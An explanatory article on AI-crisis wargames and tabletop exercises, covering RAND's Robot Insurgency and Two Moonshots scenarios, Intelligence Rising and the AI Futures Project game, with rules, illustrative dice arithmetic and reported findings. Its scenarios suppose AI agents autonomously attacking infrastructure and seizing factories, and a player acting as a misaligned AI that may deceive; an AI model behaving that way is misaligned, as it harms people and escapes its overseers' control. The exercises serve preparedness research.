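# Tabletop exercises and wargames on government response to sudden advanced AI

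## What these exercises are and why they are run

Tabletop exercises on sudden advanced AI are simulations in which officials, AI specialists and company staff spend a few hours acting out a government's response to an unexpected rise in what AI systems can do. A typical one comes from RAND, an American research organisation that has long worked for the US military. In its Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players form a Principals Committee, the group of cabinet-level officials on the US National Security Council that advises the President. The person running the game chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor and asks what they recommend. In the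 second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) launched the attack on their own. The agents have since spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories, for unknown reasons.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) compares notes from four runs of this scenario to identify what the players were trying to work out, which capabilities they wished the government had, and which playbooks (response plans written before a crisis) they found missing. For this purpose, the scenario's likelihood matters less than what it exposes. Rich Girven, a member of the RAND team, described the goal as preparedness, not prediction. Researchers at the Hoover Institution, a Stanford University think tank that is building an archive of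 wargames, similarly hold that wargames cannot predict what will happen in a crisis but can show how and why players reached a particular outcome. Some forecasters do use games for prediction. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI, drew on wargames, trend extrapolation and expert feedback, and its stated aim was predictive accuracy.

### Capability jumps, AGI and RTAI

A capability jump is a large rise in what an AI system can do that people outside its developer did not expect. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND scenario that contains a clear example. US intelligence agencies first report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a 200-billion-dollar programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within twelve months. A leading American AI company then asks Washington for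 direct support because its own system has crossed a performance threshold that the company regards as AGI, so the players learn of the jump only after it has happened.

AGI is, roughly, AI that matches humans at most intellectual work, but definitions vary. Smith and colleagues contrast definitions that require human-level performance at every intellectual task with others that emphasize a system's ability to reach superhuman levels quickly. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. These differences affected play in Two Moonshots, where Predd and colleagues found that players' sense of how much time they had to act depended on what they took AGI to be. Players who thought it would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would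 mean bypassing the government's normal procedures.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) uses a different term, radically transformative AI (RTAI), for the most advanced technology in Intelligence Rising, a game about rival states and companies racing to build advanced AI. The game's designers define RTAI by its effect on society rather than by comparison with a human mind. "Transformative" AI would change society about as much as electricity or the internal combustion engine did. RTAI would change it about as much as farming and the steam engine did, the technologies behind the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Players can reach RTAI with a single goal-driven agent, which the designers label AGI, or with "comprehensive AI services", a broad collection of more specialised systems. A machine that matched human intellect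 on every test but that hardly anyone used would count as AGI on some definitions, but not as RTAI.

Governments tend to hear of a jump late because companies build the most advanced systems and employ many of the people who could judge them. Many players in Robot Insurgency noted that most AI talent is in the private sector, and that officials trying to follow a rogue AI would depend on information from the owners of the affected networks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that unless a state slows AI progress or invests in looking ahead, it will always be dealing with the effects of the previous generation of systems. They point out that car regulation took about a hundred years to bring death rates near their lowest level, and that social media went unregulated for more than a decade. They also built this lag into the rules of Intelligence Rising, where companies pull ahead by default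 and states have to handle the consequences. Governments fall behind in most of their games, but because the rules favor that result, it is weak evidence about real governments.

### Kinds of game

People in the field use "tabletop exercise" and "wargame" loosely. A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation, usually lasting hours, in which players respond to an unfolding scenario. In a wargame, players face opposition and their decisions change what happens next. A wargame need not involve a war, and *What Extraordinary Games Are Actually About* (2025), a guide from the American research organisation CNA, lists the belief that games suit only military problems as a misconception. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use "wargame" as the general term and divide wargames into three sizes, which differ in length and in adjudication, which means deciding the result of players' actions.

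| Type | Playing time | Preparation | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision game | One to two hours | The least of the three | Often none: players answer questions and explain their reasons, and any later event follows a script |
| Tabletop exercise | Longer, usually some hours | More | Often a single facilitator, using judgement or a structured set of rules |
| Multi-day wargame | Several days, sometimes more than a week | Months, up to a year or longer | Usually a separate group of adjudicators, with facilitators and note-takers |

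On this scale, RAND's AGI exercises seem closer to decision games than to tabletop exercises, which is what RAND calls them. They last two hours, players prepare nothing, and the organisers write both turns in advance. Smith and colleagues chose this light format so that they could repeat it with many different audiences, because they valued a wide range of experience on such an uncertain subject. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in a fuller sense, because teams playing states and companies choose their actions, some of them secret, and a facilitator decides on the spot what those actions achieve. Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a longer, full-day exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in spring 2025, and this became the basis of CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. A multi-day game could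 model events more faithfully and in finer detail, but it would take much more of experts' time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a full-scale wargame on RTAI, with many more actors than their own game, would probably be worth running.

Games of similar size can serve different purposes. Elizabeth Bartels, co-director of RAND's Center for Gaming, sorts policy games into four types by what their organisers want to learn (summarised in Gruetzemacher et al.). A *system exploration* game is used to find out how experts understand a problem and expect it to develop. RAND's Viral Uplift scenario largely serves this purpose. An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) found that players' recommendations across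 ten exercises depended partly on whether they saw AI as multiplying existing biological threats or as changing them altogether.

An *alternative conditions* game changes the situation to see how decisions change. RAND could do this with its existing games, which have put players through nine different AGI crises in the same two-hour format. Smith and colleagues mention a comparison across scenarios as possible later work. *Innovation* games look for options beyond the usual ones. Some Robot Insurgency players, for example, proposed building physical shutdown switches into robots and other networked machines.

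The fourth type, *evaluation*, judges players' actions against a standard, and has few AI examples. Intelligence Rising comes close because its rules set out how each team can win and how everybody can lose, but its designers made it mainly to teach. A clearer case would be a game that tested whether a cabinet could carry out a written plan for an AI emergency. The Robot Insurgency players thought the United States had not yet done the thinking such a plan would need.

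### Two lines of descent

RAND's AGI exercises take their format from work it did for the US Air Force in the early 1990s, after the Soviet Union broke up, on what the spread of nuclear weapons would mean for American strategy. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, wrote four scenarios, set in the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia, and 239 people from Washington's defence policy world took part in at least one. Groups of six to twelve acted as advisers to the President and wrote a decision memo at each step. They began on "the day of" a critical change in the nuclear situation and moved on to "the day after", when someone had used a nuclear weapon. They then went back months or years to "the day before" and asked which policies might have made the crisis less likely or less damaging.

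The team had considered other methods. A review of published work would have covered only the small part of the policy community that publishes, and long interviews would have taken too much time. A survey would have produced percentages that looked more precise than they were, because the sample was not random and the answers depended on how the questions were worded. Millot and his co-authors also considered two-sided games, with one group playing the United States and another a new nuclear power. They rejected these because the games might have diverged, leaving little to compare, and because running them would have distracted the researchers from watching the players. The AGI series has kept the one-sided design. Its players advise the US President, and no team plays China, even in Two Moonshots, where China's programme is half of the problem.

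In 1995 RAND applied the method to attacks on computer networks, in support of a board on information warfare that the Secretary of Defense had just formed. Molander, Riddile and Wilson ran one scenario six times between January and June, as they describe in *Strategic Information Warfare* (1996). The scenario was a conflict around the year 2000 between Iran and the United States and its allies, in which networks in the United States were as exposed as those near the fighting. The researchers judged the method well suited to a subject that was new, technically complex and unfamiliar to most policymakers, as AGI is. Several of the difficulties they recorded, including not knowing who is attacking, recurred thirty years later in Robot Insurgency. They also noticed that the more time people spent on the subject, the more hard problems they saw without solutions. People may have been learning,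 or they may have been reacting to a vivid crisis, and there was no way to tell which from the exercises.

Use of the AGI version has grown quickly. In October 2025, Girven counted 52 two-hour runs over the previous year, totaling more than 1,400 hours of play across all players. The number of simulations is now in the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

The second tradition developed among academics who study catastrophic risk. In July 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, tried out an unstructured role-play about AI strategy. Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher then revised it for two years.

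*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) compares role-play with other ways of exploring how AI might develop. Novels and films have to entertain, so they lean towards extremes. Experts writing within a single discipline provide depth, but their predictions have a poor record. Surveys collect people's beliefs without their reasons, and video games let people take part but not build a future together. Role-play lets people with different knowledge do that, though it depends heavily on the facilitator's skill and can be derailed by gaps in the group's knowledge. Avin saw an unmet need for AI games that were both realistic and engaging, which led directly to Intelligence Rising.

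While the game was still free-form, its designers tried adding teams. They found that players who neither built advanced AI nor governed the companies building it had little to do and seldom changed the outcome, which is one reason the later game has so few sides. A five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019 produced the first structured version, with turns and a chart of technologies to research. Testing of an online version began in April 2020, during the pandemic, and in-person play resumed in 2022.

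### Planning for a crisis nobody can predict

RAND runs games about AGI because it expects policy to develop through crises and particular incidents that demand a response. Smith and colleagues argue that AGI's effects could be very large but that nobody can say what form they will take, so the US government is unlikely to deal with them mainly through policy made in advance. The government can still plan for contingencies, which takes less foresight than writing a law to prevent the problem. Officials can see the need for a fast way to trace an attack, or for communications that keep working if the main networks fail, without knowing which AI system will be responsible. RAND sets its games only 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that little else has changed, so whatever they lack in the game is close to what the government lacks today.

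Running these exercises does not require a belief that AGI is near. According to RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), national security leaders need to be ready to adapt their plans whether they are optimistic or sceptical about the technology's prospects.

A harder objection is that waiting for a crisis may rule out the best options. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that states which do not act before the first "warning shots" may struggle to govern advanced AI effectively afterwards. They think the best chance of a good outcome is to recognise the problem early, build trust over years and then sign agreements that each side can verify. An emergency playbook cannot replace those years of building trust. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* also argues for starting early, at least on the tools and plans for responding to a crisis, which it says must exist long before the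 crisis arrives. The 1993 exercises made room for prevention by ending on "the day before". In the AGI series, only some runs include a comparable step, called backcasting, in which players ask what anyone could have done beforehand to prevent or soften the events.

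## How the main exercises work

The three best-documented exercises give their players very different amounts of control. In Intelligence Rising, four teams together invent the history of the next decade or so. In RAND's AGI exercises, a single group advises the President, but the second half of the crisis is the same whatever the group advises. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, runs a game that is as open-ended as Intelligence Rising but starts later, when AI has already begun to speed up AI research, and has one player act as the AI.

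### Intelligence Rising: from free play to rules

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes the two years in which the game had almost no rules. Players usually chose their own roles, from presidents and generals to company heads and campaigners, and could attempt anything they had time for. A game ran for four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. In every turn the players negotiated and then took private and public actions. The facilitator decided what each action achieved, sometimes using random numbers, and told the players how the world had changed. Always choosing the most likely action would produce a decade without surprises, so to stay realistic, players had a rule of thumb that about one action in ten should be something they thought had only a 10% chance of happening in reality.

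In one of these games, held in Cambridge, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The scenario ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income that kept most people content, and China about to send 10,000 settlers to Mars. AGI reportedly existed, and sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75%. These outcomes depended on three people's moves and one facilitator's view of how the world works. In a debrief after each game, the facilitator revealed any secrets and the players could dispute how their actions had turned out.

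That freedom made it hard to see patterns across games, so the structured version of September 2019 fixed the teams, the order of play and the research system. It had two state teams and two company teams. In its eight-player form, the United States and China each had a president and a defence chief, while Alphabet (Google's parent company) and the Chinese technology group Tencent each had a chief executive and a head of the AI lab. Some later games have used other companies, but four teams are still typical, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025).

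Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and decides where to put its research effort. A policy action can be almost anything, such as a treaty proposal, a tax on technology companies, a hacking operation or an attempt to hire away a rival's researchers. Teams commit to their choices before they know what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves everything at once. A team may keep a policy action or its research secret, in which case the facilitator works out the result in private. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the limit of two actions as an "attention economy". A president who uses both actions on a summit and a spying campaign cannot also address unemployment that turn, however serious it has become.

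Teams do research using units called "talent", which represent scarce AI researchers. They place their talent on a technology tree, a chart of boxes that runs from existing techniques on the left to the most advanced systems on the right. A team has to complete earlier boxes before starting later ones, and each completed technology makes new products and capabilities available. In the 2019 version, a team rolled one die for each unit of talent it had assigned to a project. Policy actions could also move talent around the world, so a government could slow a company down without acting directly on its laboratories.

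Four scores, also introduced in the 2019 version, track what else a team can spend: soft power (influence through persuasion and reputation), hard power (chiefly military force), cyber power (the ability to break into computer systems and defend one's own) and a budget. In one later online game, the China team spent four points of soft power on pressing the Americans to share AI technology, and some turns afterwards spent three of hard power and seven of cyber power on attacking Alphabet. The 2019 game also had a single score for global stability, which Avin and colleagues called "world chaos". It covered the harm AI did to the world, including the possibility that excitement about AI would distract governments from inequality or climate change.

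The 2020 online version simplified the research system. The growing number of options had often overwhelmed players of the earlier game, and some chose at random. The new tree has two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Each lane has numbered levels, and the fourth leads to RTAI. The designers also added "concerns", ready-made harmful effects of AI products that players can try to reduce. Players saw the board in Google Slides and negotiated on Discord, a chat service. Many kept using the digital materials when they met in person again.

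The online version also introduced formal victory conditions, as well as conditions under which all teams lose together. In the game in which China attacked Alphabet, one way for China to win was to build up overwhelming cyber power. The completion of RTAI would also have ended the game. A member of the American team complained afterwards that one team could win, or all could lose, but there was no shared victory. This matters when interpreting players' decisions about treaties, because an agreement in such a game can prevent a loss but cannot by itself bring victory.

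Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the new rules for each of these two versions, and neither list includes elections. Elections seem to enter the game through the facilitator's account of events. With two-year turns, an American presidential election falls every second turn. In the same online game, a populist won the presidency, largely because the US government had failed to honour an AI agreement it had sponsored. When the American players later tried to make amends by accepting Chinese leadership, the facilitator gave the move very low odds with a populist in office.

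A game usually ends when a team completes and deploys RTAI. In the online version, a die roll then determines whether the system is safe, and safety research that the teams have completed improves the odds. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators differed slightly in how they judged the safety of an advanced system and in how they handled a state's attempt to nationalise a company.

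In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which plays roughly the same role for AI regulation as the technology tree does for research. *Intelligence Rising*, a description of the game by CSER, the Cambridge centre where Avin worked on it, lists five versions for different audiences, including a board game and a free-form role-play for AI researchers and senior decision-makers. A standard session has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours, covering ten to fourteen years of game time in five to seven turns.

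### One turn with numbers

The following turn shows how these rules work together. It uses the game's own procedure, but the events and all the numbers, including the scores and costs, are illustrative, as is the rule that a research project succeeds if at least one die shows a six.

It is the second turn, which covers 2028 and 2029. Both companies have reached level 2 of the language lane. During the negotiations the two governments agree in principle to let inspectors into each other's AI companies, and to allow no work on level 3 for the time being. Then each team writes down its moves:

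- **The US government** spends two points of soft power, in public, to propose the inspection agreement. In secret, it spends two of cyber power to spy on the Chinese company.
- **The Chinese government** spends one point of soft power, in public, to accept the agreement. In secret, it spends two points of budget on luring researchers away from the American company.
- **The American company** spends one point of soft power on advertising its safety record and one of budget on a new office to attract researchers. It puts one unit of talent on a tutoring product in public and the other four on level 3 in secret.
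- **The Chinese company** spends one point of budget on cutting its prices abroad and, in secret, one of cyber power on protecting its systems. All three of its units of talent go to level 3, also in secret.

Each government has one unit of talent of its own and puts it on safety research.

The facilitator starts with the dice for research. The American company has four, which give it about a 52% chance (1 − (5/6)⁴) of rolling at least one six and reaching level 3. A fifth die would have raised that to 60%, but the company put it into the tutoring product. It rolls a six and has its breakthrough. The Chinese company, with three dice and a 42% chance, fails. The tutoring product and both governments' safety projects, each with one die and a one-in-six chance, also fail.

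Policy actions take more judgement. Both governments want the agreement, so the facilitator lets it pass without a roll. Spying would normally succeed on a four or higher, but the Chinese company has strengthened its defences, so the facilitator requires a five or higher. The Americans roll a five, so the spying succeeds. The new office attracts nobody. The price cuts gain the Chinese company a point of soft power, and China's recruitment drive succeeds and moves one unit of talent from the American company to the Chinese one.

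The recruitment also creates a timing problem. If the researchers left before the breakthrough, the American company should have rolled three dice for level 3, with a 42% chance of success, instead of four. Since all moves happen at once, the example's rules don't specify which came first. The facilitator decides that the researchers left at the end of 2029, so the breakthrough stands.

| Team (illustrative values) | Soft power | Hard power | Cyber power | Budget | Talent |
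|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 6 → 4 | 8 | 5 → 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Chinese government | 5 → 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 → 4 | 1 |
| American company | 3 → 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 → 4 | 5 → 4 |
| Chinese company | 2 → 3 | 0 | 3 → 2 | 4 → 3 | 3 → 4 |

The facilitator now publicly announces an inspection agreement, cheap Chinese AI services around the world, and a new concern about job losses. Players receive the rest of the news in private messages. The American company learns that it has reached level 3. The US government learns that the Chinese company is breaking the agreement, but does not know that the American company has done the same. It also cannot accuse China without admitting to the spying.

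The American team cannot respond to any of this until the next turn, two game years later. In the online game described above, for example, the team had already used both its actions when Alphabet openly started research on human-level AI, so it could not respond when China attacked.

The same kind of arithmetic shows how the final safety roll affects a race. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team has finished RTAI and has a 60% chance that it is safe. If the team waits one turn and completes another piece of safety research, the chance rises to 70%. But a rival with four units of talent has a 52% chance of finishing its own RTAI during that turn, and would deploy it at once with only a 40% chance of safety. The overall chance of a safe outcome after waiting is 0.52 × 0.4 + 0.48 × 0.7, or about 54%, so even a team that cared only about safety would do better to deploy immediately.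 Waiting improves the odds only if the rival's chance of finishing is below one in three. If the rival has two units of talent, its chance is 31%, and waiting raises the overall chance of a safe outcome to 61%. In a game with these values, taking talent away from a rival or reaching an agreement with it can therefore do as much for safety as more safety research.

### RAND's two-hour meeting

In RAND's exercises, ten to sixteen people sit as the Principals Committee, with the facilitator as chair. There are no dice, scores or rival teams. Smith and colleagues describe the acting as light. A player playing the Secretary of State, for example, should represent the State Department's interests and responsibilities but need not imitate any real Secretary. Some groups play no roles and answer from their own experience.

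In the first turn, a subject expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis, and players ask questions. They work out what the events mean for national security, discuss courses of action that, in the scenario, their staffs have prepared, and decide what to recommend to the President. The facilitator draws out views and gets the group to think through the consequences. In Robot Insurgency, the facilitator asks how to respond to an attack when there are several possible suspects, and what could prevent another one.

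The second turn moves the scenario on, usually for the worse, and the group goes through the same steps again. Its earlier advice does not affect the new briefing. In Robot Insurgency, a committee that wanted to retaliate against China in the first turn and one that wanted to wait for evidence both learn, a week later, that AI agents acted on their own. China does not respond to either committee, because nobody plays China and the facilitator does not invent its moves. At the end of the turn, the facilitator asks players to look back at their original recommendations, which gives the first committee a chance to reconsider. Every group faces nearly the same two briefings, which keeps the runs comparable, though the team made small changes to Robot Insurgency along the way to sharpen the discussion.

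The results come from the discussion. A notetaker records the key issues (the judgements that recommendations depend on, such as who carried out an attack) and the capabilities and playbooks that players say or imply they want.

RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare notes from all the runs of a scenario. In every run of Robot Insurgency, for example, players doubted that the government could shut down robots, vehicles and control systems on a wide scale. One key issue the analysts recorded was what options exist for switching off particular systems instead of all of them. One capability they recorded was targeted shutdown in cooperation with the companies that build and operate the machines. The matching plan would cover how to find, track and disable infected systems.

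RAND looked for players first among current and former officials whose offices worked closely on AI policy, then in agencies with national security duties that AGI might affect, and then through recommendations. It invited people from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies, and deliberately mixed technical specialists with policymakers who had no technical background. The four Robot Insurgency groups had 14, 13, 12 and 11 members, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of the 50 seats.

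*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises that brought the format to Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Again there were two turns. The crisis concerned FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. The government in the scenario had backed the model, so the ministers had a stake in it, a feature with no close parallel in the American exercises that RAND has written up.

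### The AI Futures Project's game

The AI Futures Project's game starts in April 2027 of the group's own scenario. An American company has just built a "superhuman coder", an AI system better at programming than any person. China has stolen the system's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy, so research is speeding up in both countries. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the game takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people.

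The game starts in April 2027 because the organisation's researchers regard that as the last point in their scenario that comes close to a robust prediction. Before then, they think governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way and no company is likely to have security good enough to keep China out. Afterwards, they expect major governments to consider extreme measures, and the possible futures vary too much for a single forecast. From that point, the game lets players find out what they would do. RAND also sets its crises in the near future, 12 to 18 months away, but for a different reason. AI is improving so quickly that its researchers wanted to explore what a crisis could look like in the short term.

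One player acts as the AI, with goals drawn from a distribution of possibilities. In one game the AI may have the goals its makers intended, and in the next it may be misaligned, with goals they did not intend. The player can negotiate, help or deceive on the AI's behalf while the governments and the company are still making their decisions. In Intelligence Rising, a die roll at the end determines whether the AI is misaligned. RAND's Robot Insurgency includes AI agents only in the briefing, and players cannot talk to them.

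Most games continue until somebody develops superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. The AI Futures Project reports that play varies widely before then. In some games, governments barely notice and let the leading company take over, while a few games have ended in a third world war. The project's short public description covers the opening position and the length of play, but not how the organisers decide whether an invasion or a cyberattack succeeds. This gap is important because the same players could reach a war or a truce depending on the ruling.

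The organisation has used the game to teach others and to test its own thinking. More than a dozen runs, with hundreds of people, informed *AI 2027*. The number of runs has since passed 30. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, staff of the US Congress, and journalists. Other groups can ask the organisation to run the game for them or run it themselves.

### Runs and records

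The best-documented Intelligence Rising games are the 43 that Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher facilitated between September 2020 and July 2024, which total almost 200 hours of play. Five took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, and had 20 to 60 players each. Existing groups arranged the other 38, usually with 8 to 12 players. These groups included seven think tanks or charities, seven university courses, four AI companies and two insurers. The breakdown has no separate category for governments.

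Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, listing the main events and rating eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats, but they did so for 17 of the 43 games. For the study, the three facilitators each wrote answers to a set of questions, using the forms as a reminder. They then grouped the answers in a session led by Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, and the published findings are what the three agreed they had seen.

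Avin and colleagues had held more than 30 events, with anything from 3 to 70 participants, before the period covered by those 43 games, so the total up to July 2024 is above 70. This doesn't include games with the policy tree, which the study excluded. Play has continued under Technology Strategy Roleplay, a charity set up in 2022 to look after the game. Its entry in the Charity Commission's register for England and Wales records an income of £306,497 and spending of £220,105 for the year to April 2025.

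RAND's exercises are shorter and much more frequent. Girven counted 52 runs, with an average of 13 or 14 players, and the total has since reached the hundreds. Three after-action reports, the organisers' written accounts of what players did, cover 20 runs: six of Two Moonshots, four of Robot Insurgency and ten of Viral Uplift, the last with 119 participants. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, RAND's operating income and philanthropic gifts fund the exercises, and donors have no influence on the findings.

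| | Intelligence Rising | RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises | AI Futures Project's exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State; the charity Technology Strategy Roleplay since 2022 | RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI; RAND Europe and partners for the European version | AI Futures Project |
| Dates | First role-play in July 2017; structured since September 2019; analysed games from September 2020 to July 2024 | About a year of runs up to October 2025; still in use in 2026 | More than a dozen runs before *AI 2027* appeared in 2025; more since |
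| Runs | 43 analysed; more than 70 events in all by July 2024 | 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025; hundreds by August 2026; three in Europe | More than 30 |
| Players | Usually 8 to 12, in four teams | 10 to 16, in one group; 15 to 20 in Europe | 8 to 14, one of them as the AI |
| Length | About four hours, covering 10 to 14 years | Two hours, in two turns | Four hours, starting in April 2027 |
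| Adjudication | Facilitator's judgement, with dice for research and for the safety of the final system | None: both turns follow a script | Procedure not set out in the public description |
| Published record | Rules in Avin and colleagues; facilitators' reflections in Gruetzemacher and colleagues | After-action reports by Predd and colleagues, Smith and colleagues and Shenk and colleagues; European findings in Shamir and colleagues | Short description by the AI Futures Project; the game also informed *AI 2027* |

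## Judging a company's claim to have built AGI

In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, the President's advisers must respond to two AI programmes without knowing whether either will achieve what its backers expect. The first turn concerns China's $200 billion attempt to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second, an American company says it has already reached AGI and wants the US government's support.

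RAND ran the scenario six times. Unlike Robot Insurgency, which opens with 26 deaths, Two Moonshots opens with an intelligence report, so the size of the emergency depends on how much of the news the players believe. The order of the news may also matter. By the time the company makes its claim, the committee has spent half the session on a Chinese programme with a one-year deadline, so supporting the company can look like the solution to a problem they already have. A group that heard from the company first might be more sceptical.

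### Whether the claim is true

Predd and colleagues found that players had to judge technical claims in both turns. The company makes its claim explicitly, while China's is implied by its twelve-month programme, which makes sense only if AGI is about a year's work away. The agencies could be right about what the Party has decided even if the Party is wrong about how long AGI will take.

Players debated what was slowing AI companies down, and often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulation. They also saw a chance to give companies proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. The same debate matters for China's deadline, because money speeds up research only if it can buy what the research lacks. A government with 200 billion dollars can build power stations, but it may not be able to buy a missing scientific idea or chips that foreign suppliers refuse to sell.

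How much Washington should trust the news also depends on how it arrives. In Girven's summary of the scenario, China announces its programme, while Predd and colleagues describe an intelligence report of a Party decision. A government may announce a programme to impress its rivals. A secret decision is harder to dismiss as a bluff, but the source could be mistaken, or China could have planted the story.

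The premise also differs from what Chinese companies have been doing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes developers racing along other axes of progress, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of Beijing's policy priorities. A single national sprint to AGI would therefore be a change of direction, and a careful committee would want strong evidence of it. The scenario is less likely for this reason, but it is just as useful as practice because a government would be unprepared for such a change.

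The American company claims both that its system passed a certain threshold and that passing it amounts to AGI. Examiners can check the first claim by rerunning the tests. The second depends on how AGI is defined, so committee members could confirm every score and still disagree about whether the company has built AGI.

The company also has an interest in the answer, because it is more likely to get the help it is asking for if officials believe that its system is AGI. It controls access to the system as well. In Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues reported that players wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly. Some players imagined a team inside government and others a standing arrangement with AI companies. An arrangement with companies would suit a hunt for rogue agents, where everyone wants the same answer, better than a check on one company's claim.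 The check would be done either by the company making the claim or by a competitor with reasons to play down the achievement.

The Two Moonshots players wanted the government to build the capacity to understand advanced AI at home and abroad. Girven puts credible technical verification first among the themes that ran through the six runs. In Viral Uplift, where the crisis was an AI-designed virus, the proposals similarly included monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities and doing more intelligence and counterintelligence work, according to Shenk and colleagues.

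RAND treats each issue that players' advice depended on as a task analysts could start before a crisis. Preparing to judge a claim of AGI could mean writing tests, keeping them secret from the companies, and giving some outside specialists security clearance.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why secret tests would help. Suppose that before seeing results, the committee thinks there is a 30% chance that the company has built AGI. A real AGI would pass the company's tests 90% of the time, while a lesser system would pass 40% of the time because the company chose the tests and has practised on similar ones. If the system passes, the chance that the claim is true is (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 49%.

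The government then sets tasks that the company has never seen. A real AGI would again pass 90% of the time, but a lesser system would pass only 10% of the time. If a system's luck on one set of tests has no bearing on its luck on the other, passing the government's tests raises the chance that the claim is true from about 50% after the company's tests to about 90%, and failing them lowers it to about 10%.

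### Whether being first brings a lasting advantage

Even if a company's claim is true, it might not be an emergency. Players debated how American security would suffer if China built AGI first. They wanted the government to be able to quickly assess whether AGI gives its first owner a lasting advantage, and what that owner could gain from it over the long term.

One argument for a lasting advantage is that AI can speed up AI research, so a small lead grows. CIGI's workshop in Ottawa considered one such trajectory, in which developers run many AGI systems in parallel and those systems speed up progress further. But a rival may catch up by stealing the system, hiring the people who built it, or repeating the work once it knows AGI is possible. A company may also have an AGI for years before the system changes an army or an economy.

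Predd and colleagues found that players' willingness to consider riskier options depended on what they thought being first was worth. These options would have helped American AI development but made relations with China less stable, and in a crisis might have given one side a reason to strike first.

The belief that AGI would confer a decisive advantage can do harm even if it is wrong. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race driven by this belief would put American security at serious risk. They propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient instead, to deter conflict over AI without disrupting American progress. The idea draws on the Cold War, when each superpower feared a surprise attack less once it could survive one and retaliate. A government that expected to survive a rival's head start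 would have less reason to take a company's claim on trust.

RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models the same trade-off mathematically, weighing the benefits of being first against the risks of going faster. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Holding back becomes harder for either side as the benefits of being first seem larger and more permanent.

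The value of being first also determines how much proof a player should demand. To continue the example, suppose that emergency support for a company that has not built AGI wastes money and goodwill. One player thinks that failing to support a company that has built it would be four times as bad, because China would take a permanent lead. This player should support the company if the claim has more than a 20% chance of being true (1 ÷ (1 + 4)). The company's own tests are therefore enough, since they put the chance at 49%.

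Another player expects any lead to disappear soon and puts the loss from missing it at half a unit. This player needs a 67% chance (1 ÷ (1 + 0.5)), so would refuse. The two players give the President opposite advice even though they agree on every fact about the system. The government's tests would settle their disagreement, because a pass puts the chance above both players' thresholds and a failure puts it below both.

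### How much time is left

Players disagreed about how much time they had for tests, largely because they defined AGI differently. If AGI means a system that can do most office work at a human level, the country has months or years while businesses learn to use it. If it means a system that will soon be far beyond human ability, the important decisions may fall within weeks.

People who believed in a first-mover advantage were ready to bypass the government's usual processes. In Washington, these normally include review by several departments, legal advice and, for large sums, a vote in Congress. They are slow partly because they give sceptical officials a chance to object. A committee that skips them loses some of this checking, which it needs most when acting on an unproven claim.

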